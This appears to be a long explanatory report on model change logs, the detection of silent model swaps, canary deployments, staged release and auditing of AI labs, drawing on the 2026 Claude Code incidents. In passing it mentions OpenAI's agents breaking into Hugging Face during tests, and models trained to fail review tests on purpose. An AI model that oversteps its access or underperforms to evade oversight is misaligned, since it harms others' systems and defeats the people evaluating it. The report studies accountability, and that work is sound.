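The 100-word limit on most final answers and a 25-word limit on text between the tool's actions took effect on April 16, after weeks of testing had found nothing wrong. Engineers found the 3 percent drop, which affected two models, only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations. They withdrew the limits on April 20.

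At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20, and two overlapped for 12 days. Each change affected different users, so the complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints.

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had better evidence. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes. The article also relays complaints that the postmortem did not address. Some users objected that Claude Code hands tasks to a cheaper model more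 often than they expect, which they can see only in detailed logs. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more of its staff use the exact public version of the tool, and improve its automated code review. It also promised a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that could trade off against intelligence. This last promise works only if somebody recognises such a change, and the engineers who wrote the March 26 change thought of it as an efficiency improvement.

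The explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, proposed that a notice include what changed, when, who was affected and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat. He thought the postmortem met this standard. But he also thought that during an incident, developers most need to hear that the company is looking into it, even before it knows the cause.

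### Detecting unannounced changes

Customers can partly protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by a name that the provider has tied to one fixed version. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that customers have had no practical way to verify that the model behind the name stays the same.

Their 2025 method sends the letter "x" every hour and requests a single token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares the averages of two batches, then shuffles the batches together many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large.

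The researchers tried the method on models they had altered by known amounts. It scored 0.915, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods that scored lower.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights anyone can download, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were real without the providers' records.

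In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect model changes from output text alone. The method does not need log probabilities, which were available from only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its response with either of two words. After even a small change to the weights, the model usually picks the same one every time. An unchanged model would give the same word three times in a row on a single prompt a quarter of the time, but would do so on all of five independent prompts only about once in 1,000 tries.

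This method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days it found 8 lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This finding is stronger evidence than the other seven because a separate record confirms it.

Other tests check whether a service is running the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measured whether answers differed more between the two sources than within each. With the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test typically caught altered models 77.4 percent of the time. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, where false alarms would account for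 only one or two.

Newer tests are cheaper and more accurate. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model 250 times to pick from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five cents. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. With so few cases, however, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent.

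A customer that tests an honest provider every month at the 5 percent significance level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing the provider. Miao and colleagues found that small, harmless changes to the prompt or settings also often triggered alarms for some models, and their test cannot distinguish these changes from a swapped model.

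*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a test of whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort customers pay for. The test sends a reseller the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the paid level and once at a lower one, then repeats this with new puzzles. If the reseller secretly gives both requests the same low effort, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the answer at the paid level would be better seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. In a controlled trial, the test wrongly cleared 3.7 percent of services that had cut the effort. Six of seven commercial resellers failed at least one audit. But the test could certify only 20 of the 27 models tried, so failing does not always prove cheating.

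A dishonest provider could also recognise known test questions and send them to the genuine model while sending everything else to a cheaper one, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the same paper, programs trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's did no better than guessing.

The bigger limitation for holding labs to account is that most of these tests compare a reseller's service with the lab's own. When the lab changes the model, the reference changes too, unless somebody stored answers from the old version. Tests of the API also would not have detected the faults of March and April 2026, which were in Claude Code.

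### When an update becomes a new model

Legislators have had trouble defining which model changes are large enough to warrant a new card and a new safety assessment. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what qualifies. A lab could set a high threshold, but it can't raise it later without disclosing it, because it has to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic has also argued that labs should update their published documents when they substantially modify a model, which leaves the same phrase open to interpretation.

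The EU's rule depends on who makes the change. If another company modifies a lab's model, it may become the provider of a new one if the modification significantly alters the model, meaning it causes a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than a pharmacy chain would need to adapt a model to its own leaflets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most such adaptations fall below the threshold.

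Under these guidelines, further training by the lab itself never creates a new model, however extensive the training is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this training is part of the same model's lifecycle. This avoids arguments about where one model ends and the next begins, and the lab's duties continue throughout. But a regulator can't use the model's legal identity to determine whether the model on sale in June is still the one the lab assessed in January.

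Computation is also a poor measure of how much users will notice. Adding word limits to Claude Code took no training but lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent, while a long training run might improve only the model's Finnish. SB 53 has a related gap because it covers modified models, and a lab could argue that changing the system prompt or lowering the default effort level does not modify the model.

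### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same difficulty with medical devices that contain AI. If manufacturers needed permission for every significant update, patients would wait months for improvements. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a range of future changes when it approves the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

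*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists what a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

Suppose the lab sells its assistant to hospitals for checking whether patients can take two medicines together. Its plan might read:

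1. **Planned changes.** The lab may change the length and wording of answers, add newly approved medicines each month, and install faster inference software. It may not add advice on children's doses, move to a new base model or loosen the safety filters.
2. **Method.** Before each release, the lab puts the 200 pharmacists' questions to the complete new version ten times. The average score may not fall more than 2 points below that of the version the regulator first approved.
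3. **Impact.** Shorter answers could omit warnings, and the model could confuse a new medicine with one that has a similar name. For each danger, the lab names the questions that test for it and explains how it would restore the old version.

The approved version averaged 94 percent. The update that shortens answers averages 89, so the lab has to fix it or apply for a new approval. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, an unchanged version would fail this test by chance about 1 percent of the time.

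The fixed starting point matters more than the size of the limit. Suppose the lab makes three updates that each lower the score by 0.8 points. Each would pass if compared with its predecessor, but the third fails when compared with the approved version because it scores 2.4 points lower.

Such a plan suits a device with a stated purpose better than a general assistant, which people use for purposes that nobody listed. A plan for ChatGPT in early 2025 might well have allowed changes of tone based on user feedback, and the April update would have passed if the plan had no test for flattery. A lab should have to add a test to the plan after every serious incident. Even if no regulator approves the plan for a general assistant, an outside auditor could hold it and check each release against it.

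### A public change log and a confidential one

Labs themselves need change records, at least the versions and times. The recorded reasons and risk labels deserve more suspicion. Outsiders can check some of the dates with repeated prompts and their own session files, as Laurenzo did, but not for models that only the lab's staff use.

Disclosing that a lab has relaxed a filter can show attackers where to probe, and publishing the full system prompt may help competitors. Most users would be satisfied with much less than full disclosure. InfoQ quoted one commenter who asked only that Anthropic tell users when the system prompt has changed. A lab could publish the short version below on the day of each change, with a delay for security fixes, and keep the longer one for auditors and regulators.

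| Entry | Public log | Confidential log |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Product, model and version number | Exact version of every component, including the system prompt |
| Dates | Start of release, full release and any reversal | Time of each step |
| Change | Component, and the expected effect on users | Full text or code of the change, and the reason for it |
| Tests | Any standard score that fell | Every run, with settings and results |
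| Approval | Whether the change followed the normal or emergency procedure | Who approved it, when, and who objected |

An entry for March 26 might have read, "When you resume a session after an hour, Claude Code deletes the model's older reasoning once." The word "once" would have been wrong because of a bug the engineers did not know about. But a user who noticed Claude Code losing context that week would have known which change to mention in a complaint.

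A lab could hide a noticeable change in the public log by splitting it into thirty entries, each accurately labeled "minor wording update". Few readers would work out the combined effect, but a quarterly comparison of the current version with the one from three months earlier, on the same tests, could reveal it. A lab could also describe new training as "stability improvements". That is harder if the release software automatically records which component changed, including any change to the weights.

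Splitting a risky change can also defeat the confidential log. If a lab spreads the change across several teams' entries, each reviewer approves a piece that is harmless on its own, and an auditor who samples the entries finds them all properly approved. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Anthropic found that its word limits hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. Reviewers should therefore test and approve the complete release as well as its parts, and the log should group entries by release.

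Relabelling moves a change into a category with lighter checks, such as "minor" or "emergency". Auditors can sample the minor changes and compare the number of emergencies with the number of incidents. A better safeguard is to take the choice of label away from the engineer who wants to release the change. A rule could treat any change to what the model receives, what it remembers or how long it works as a change in behaviour that needs the full set of tests. All three Claude Code changes would have met that definition, including the one its engineers considered an efficiency improvement.

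## Canary deployments and staged release

Some faults appear only when real people use a system. In a canary deployment, engineers look for these faults by releasing a change to a small share of traffic first. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground, because gas affected the birds before it affected the miners.

Labs also limit releases in other ways that can look like canaries from outside. An A/B test splits users between two versions to find out which they prefer, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, while a canary is meant to show whether the new version has broken something. In a staged release, the lab opens a model to successively larger groups of its choosing and decides at each step whether to continue. Internal deployment is the lab's own use of a model, often weeks before anyone outside hears of it.

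### How a canary works

In the shorter-answers example, the lab sent 1 percent of traffic to the updated assistant for two days. Software should choose that share at random, because volunteers may use an assistant differently from everyone else. The comparison group is another random 1 percent, which stays on the old version for the same two days. If engineers compared the canary with the previous week instead, they could mistake the effects of a school holiday for effects of the update.

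The lab also needs metrics, such as error rates and users' ratings, and a stopping rule for which results end the trial. If the rule is triggered, engineers roll back the release by returning everyone to the old version. They can do this because the model runs on the lab's own servers, whereas a lab cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

Spinnaker, an open-source release system that Netflix and Google built, can automate the decision. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default method, which tests each metric for a statistically significant difference between the two groups. The canary's score is the percentage of metrics that pass, and the team using the software sets the score required. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including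 most of those that affect users.

### CrowdStrike's update without stages

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The update changed only the data that Falcon uses to recognise attacks. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but CrowdStrike sent this data to everyone at once. A bug in the automated check that should have rejected the file let it through.

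CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many crashed machines could not run long enough to download the repair, so technicians had to fix them one at a time. If the company had first sent the update to a random 1 percent of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and its engineers could have stopped there. It later promised to release this kind of data in stages, starting with a canary deployment.

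CrowdStrike had reason to hurry because a delayed update gives attackers more time, and an AI lab has the same reason when it updates a safety filter to block a new jailbreak. But even a one-hour canary deployment would catch a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's. A lab could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by running canaries for new models while sending changes to filters and system prompts to all users at once, so outsiders should ask which kinds of change skip the canary.

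### Three faults at Anthropic

Slightly worse answers are much harder to detect than crashes. In August 2025, three faults at Anthropic got past both its evaluations and its practice of deploying to small canary groups first.

The first began on August 5, when a routing fault started sending 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

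The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25. It occasionally made the models choose words that made no sense in context. For example, a reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Engineers rolled back the misconfiguration on September 2 and added a release test for unexpected characters.

The third fault affected how a language model picks each token, which it does partly at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault depended on how many requests the chips processed together, and it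 could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. They rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault there. The postmortem dates the change to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another, a discrepancy that an automatic change record would settle.

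Anthropic's evaluations missed the poorer answers partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not appear to have a single cause. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, which made examples of the poor answers harder to find.

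Canaries have two other weaknesses that may have mattered here. First, a canary reveals only faults that affect its users more than the comparison group. If both groups' requests pass through the same faulty router, both get worse together and the comparison looks normal. Second, a canary runs for a limited time. The routing fault became serious 24 days after it began, because of a different change, and a canary for the original change would probably have ended by then.

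Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. Running them continuously is the better remedy for the routing fault, because it could have caught the increase on August 29 regardless of which change caused it.

### How much traffic a canary needs

A canary can also miss a fault because it is too small. Suppose that 1 percent of an assistant's responses are bad even when nothing is wrong. (This figure is only for illustration, since Anthropic did not publish one.) The lab wants a test with 5 percent significance, meaning that it raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the two versions are equally good. It also wants 80 percent power, meaning that it detects a real fault of a given size 80 percent of the time. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

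n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the normal rate of bad responses, p₂ is the rate with the fault, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. The results depend heavily on how many of the affected responses turn bad:

| Requests affected | Good responses among them that turn bad | Overall rate of bad responses | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
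| 0.8% | All | 1.79% | About 3,400 |
| 0.8% | One in ten | 1.08% | About 257,000 |
| 16% | All | 16.8% | About 50 |
| 16% | One in ten | 2.58% | About 1,100 |

When the fault spoils only one in ten of the affected responses, the increase to detect is a tenth as large, and the canary needs about 75 times as many requests. Claude often recovered from its mistakes, so the one-in-ten rows may be closer to what happened at Anthropic.

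A popular assistant could supply 257,000 requests quickly, but a person or a program would have to grade every response. If an automated grader catches every bad response but marks 5 percent of good ones as bad, the lab needs about 1.6 million requests per group. Privacy controls may also limit how many conversations a lab can grade.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which is false when sticky routing keeps each user on one server. Suppose the 3,400 requests come from 170 users who each send 20. If 0.8 percent of users get a wrong server, there is about a one-in-four chance that the canary includes none of them.

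Canary deployments usually miss rare, severe harms. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million requests a day, and one answer in a million contains advice that could kill someone. A canary with 1 percent of traffic handles 200,000 requests in two days, so it has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such answer. After full release, the assistant gives about ten a day. If none turn up in the canary, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 67,000 (at 95 percent confidence), or 150 dangerous answers a day at full traffic.

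The missing drug warnings were far more common than that. About 5,000 users a day asked about combining medicines, so the canary would have included about 100 of them, and about 3 would have received an answer without a necessary warning. The lab missed these because it had no metric for them. Other harms take longer than two days to appear. For example, an attacker may need weeks to find a way around a safeguard.

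### Staged release and internal use

A lab can initially limit access to a model that could do serious harm if misused. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Its staff had access for at least six weeks before the public announcement (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*). In early April 2026, about 50 partners had access and used the model to look for weaknesses in their own software (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On June 2, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Later that month, the company released Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos restricted.

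This order gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. But the partners were not a random sample, and a bank's security team has little reason to try to misuse the model. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a public release.

Even the size of the groups is unclear. Davison's and O'Brien's figures add up to about 200 organisations, but TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) gives about 150. A dated list of stages, with the number of organisations in each, would have prevented the confusion.

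Outsiders know least about internal deployment. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all address its risks, and Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy all three. A lab would write one whenever it began to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The lab would argue in the report that this use was safe, and describe the safeguards and the remaining risks. It would give most information about threats from its own employees to regulators in confidence, because publishing it could help a disloyal employee.

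This proposal would give outsiders information that the card a lab publishes at launch cannot. But a lab could avoid the report by upgrading a model in steps too small to count as substantial, or by describing its use as testing. Models can cause harm during tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A safer rule would require a report as soon as a new model can run code on the lab's systems, whatever the lab calls the activity. The lab's access logs would record when the model gained that ability.

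### The government's early access

In June 2026, a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a government stage to staged release by telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

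The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which can be months before public release, although several press reports count from public release. On the order's timetable, the government could have had Mythos Preview from early March, at least twelve days after Anthropic's staff first had it.

The administration did not publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects reports suggesting that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the review. That would be a rare outside check on internal deployment, though companies reportedly submit models only when they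 are close to launch.

The criteria have remained secret since. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the participants' names and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Conner noted on October 13 that the framework was still not public (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

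On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. Its grounds include national security and confidential business information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Most of the records are messages that identify trusted partners, whose names the government said it had derived from labs' confidential customer lists.

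There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, but they don't apply to the procedure. A lab that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid review, and a list of partners could help attackers choose targets. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations likewise asked the president to publish the framework's standards and structure, while accepting that he might withhold some parts.

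The framework is officially voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. But *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had used export controls in June to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security. After that, a lab may not feel free to refuse early access. In August, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration to explain its process and standards for restricting a model.

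The framework cannot serve as an accountability standard while its criteria are secret, because outsiders have no requirements to judge a lab against. If a lab advertised that the government had reviewed its model, a buyer could not tell whether the model had passed anything. The lab could still disclose when it submitted the model, which version it submitted and whether it changed anything afterwards, unless the framework forbids this.

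### What labs could report

Outsiders could learn little from raw canary metrics. One lab might count a response as bad when the user asks for another and report a rate of 4 percent, while a second counts only responses that fail to arrive and reports 0.1 percent. Even if both used the same definition, a lab whose customers mostly write software would get different results from one whose customers mostly want conversation. The metrics are useful inside a lab because engineers compare two groups of its users over the same days.

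Facts about the process are easier to compare:

| Item | What the lab would report | How it could game the report | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Who got access, when and in what numbers, and which kinds of change skip stages | Calling a wide release a "preview" | Access logs |
| Stopping rule | The rule, fixed before the trial, and the smallest fault it would usually catch | Setting a threshold that no likely fault would reach | Whether the rule stops a version with a planted fault |
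| Rollbacks | The number during canaries and the number after full release | Replacing a faulty version and calling the replacement an upgrade | Records from the software that directs traffic |
| Overrides | Each release that went ahead after a failed canary, with the reason | Loosening the rule during the trial | The times of changes to the rule |

The lab should report how many changes it rolled back during canaries and how many after full release, because a high number during canaries may only mean that the canaries work well. If a lab rolled back 16 changes during canaries and 4 after full release, its canaries caught 80 percent of the faults it eventually found. With 4 rollbacks during canaries and 16 after, that share would be 20 percent. Customers can sometimes check the rollbacks after full release against their own logs, but they have little chance of seeing a rollback during a canary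 that reached only 1 percent of users.

Stopping rules need the closest examination, because a lab can write one that never triggers. Suppose 1 percent of responses are normally bad and the rule ends the trial at 5 percent. If a fault affected as large a share of responses as Anthropic's did in its worst hour, and spoiled one in ten of those, the rate would rise to only 2.6 percent and the release would go ahead.

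Extra metrics can hide a failure too. A canary that fails 3 of 10 metrics scores 70 percent under Spinnaker's default method. If the team adds 20 metrics that rarely change, the same canary scores 90 percent.

A lab can also run a canary too small to detect faults reliably. With 10,000 requests in each group, a test at 5 percent significance would detect a rise from 1 to 1.08 percent only about 8 percent of the time. Repeating the trial also makes a faulty version more likely to pass. If each trial catches a fault 80 percent of the time, the version has about an even chance of passing at least one of three independent trials. The lab should therefore report every trial, including those it abandoned.

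Most of these tricks become visible if the lab reports the smallest fault that its rule would usually catch. A lab might state that its canary had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in bad responses from 1 to 1.8 percent. A pharmacy chain could then work out that the canary might miss a fault that spoiled one answer in 200. The auditor can test the claim by having the lab run a version with a known fault of that size through the canary several times, using test traffic so that no real user gets a bad answer.

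Overrides are sometimes reasonable, for instance when an unrelated outage has spoiled the comparison. The software allows for them. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes three possible outcomes for the analysis tool that Spinnaker uses: automatic promotion, automatic failure and referral to a person for approval. One override in 20 failed canaries would not be alarming, but if managers overrode 18, the stopping rule would be little more than advice, and the auditor should read the reasons they gave at the time.

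## Who checks the records

An auditor can ask why managers released a version of a model that had failed its canary test, but a lab that chooses and pays its auditor can pick one who won't ask. How far outsiders can rely on a lab's records therefore depends on who checks them, who pays for the check, and what happens when the checker finds a problem.

### Layers of checking

Large companies check important controls in layers. At the lab whose assistant left out drug warnings, the control is another team's approval of each update before wide release. Five groups could check that this happens:

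- **The release team** owns the control. Its engineers see every update and can stop one that lacks an approval within minutes, but they are also under pressure to release it.
- **Internal auditors** are employees who do not work on releases and who report to the board. They might test 40 updates a quarter and find that 3 skipped review.
- **The board of directors** tests nothing itself. Its members can ask the chief executive to explain the 3 updates, and can replace the chief executive if the answers are bad.
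- **An outside auditor** repeats some of the tests and gives an opinion that customers and investors can use.
- **A regulator** can demand records that the lab would rather keep to itself, and can fine it.

Several layers of checking protect better than one only if they can fail independently. If four layers each independently caught 80 percent of skipped reviews, about 1 in 600 would get past all four. But if every layer draws its sample from the same incomplete log, an unlogged update will get past all of them, however thorough each check is.

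### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is two pages long, counting the page of signatures, and creates no legal requirements. As Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems
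2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. (Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, and the December list names SpaceX in its place.)

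The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will need, so an auditor could spend January helping to write those standards and later judge its own work. Each company also sets its own minimum, much as managers under SAS 70 chose the controls their auditors tested. No deadline applies to the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no report a year later.

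### What Sarbanes-Oxley has and the accord lacks

American law already requires something similar for financial records, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts and inflated profits, collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the company in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave it good reason not to upset the client.

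Under the act, managers of listed companies assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. These controls are the steps that keep errors and fraud out of the published accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls work.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | The accord |
|---|---|---|
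| Criteria | A recognised control framework, and a definition of serious failure | Each company's own minimum standards |
| Independence | The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit | The word "independent", undefined |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The company |
| Who checks the auditor | A public board that inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | Nobody |
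| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully certifies a false report | None |

The definition of serious failure may be the most useful part to copy. Accountants call a flaw in a company's controls a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught. A company with even one cannot describe its controls as effective. An AI version might cover any flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a lab will release, without review, an update that could seriously injure people. Under that definition, a lab where 3 of 40 updates skipped review would probably have to report a weakness, while today it could describe its review process as "robust".

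Accounting rules define the correct figure for a company's debts, so a financial auditor can tell whether the company's controls produced it. Auditors of AI can't make the same check on a model's safety, because there is no agreed figure for how safe a model is. The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley therefore works better for approvals, versions and incident dates than for a lab's judgement that a risk is low.

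Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She is right, since the accord does not define an auditor. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' own quality. These remedies need more scrutiny than her criticism because Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and, as Fortune notes, sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses. Such rules would bring her firm business and might exclude small non-profit evaluators that have no accreditation but know more about models.

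### Auditors inside the company

Internal audit is the least expensive check to add, and listed companies, banks and public bodies already have it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe it as reporting directly to the board and having access, in principle, to everything in the company. They found little evidence that outside checks on frontier labs went beyond particular models and certificates to cover how the companies make decisions.

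They set out four choices for a lab: what to audit, who audits it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They divide what to audit into three levels. For the drug warnings, a model-level audit would ask the assistant the pharmacists' questions again. A system-level audit would check that the release software blocks an untested version. A governance-level audit would find out who can override the block, and whether that person told the board.

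Audit results go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to trick models, and to cost the most, because few auditors can test them. Findings about governance last longest, since labs rarely change who may overrule whom. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit of a single model would be out of date for most of the year, though checking who may overrule whom once a year might be enough.

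Outsourcing the whole audit function looks more independent but spreads secrets more widely. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the lab brings in outside specialists and controls which of them see the most sensitive material.

An internal audit team might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when warnings about its agents did not reach the people who restarted the hacking tests. But only about six weeks passed between the first warning and the attack, so a quarterly audit could easily have come too late. The team would have needed to follow serious alerts as they arrived. Internal auditors also depend on their board, and reporting to a board offers little protection from a founder who controls it.

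### Auditors from outside

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made the fullest proposal for outside audits. Their auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

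The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what evaluators already did when the paper came out. They rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the company as a whole.
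- **AAL-3** would take still less for granted. Nobody yet knows how to do it in practice.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This too is beyond current methods.

Stating the level would prevent the common mistake of assuming that every expert review is thorough. A lab can now announce that "independent experts reviewed our safeguards" whether the experts spent three days with a chatbot or three months with the company's files. A pharmacy chain that saw an AAL-1 label would know that the experts had largely taken the lab's word. But a lab that had passed at AAL-2 could still have a dangerous product, because the level measures confidence in the review's conclusion, not the product's safety.

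For the higher levels, auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, records of decisions and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. He argued that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

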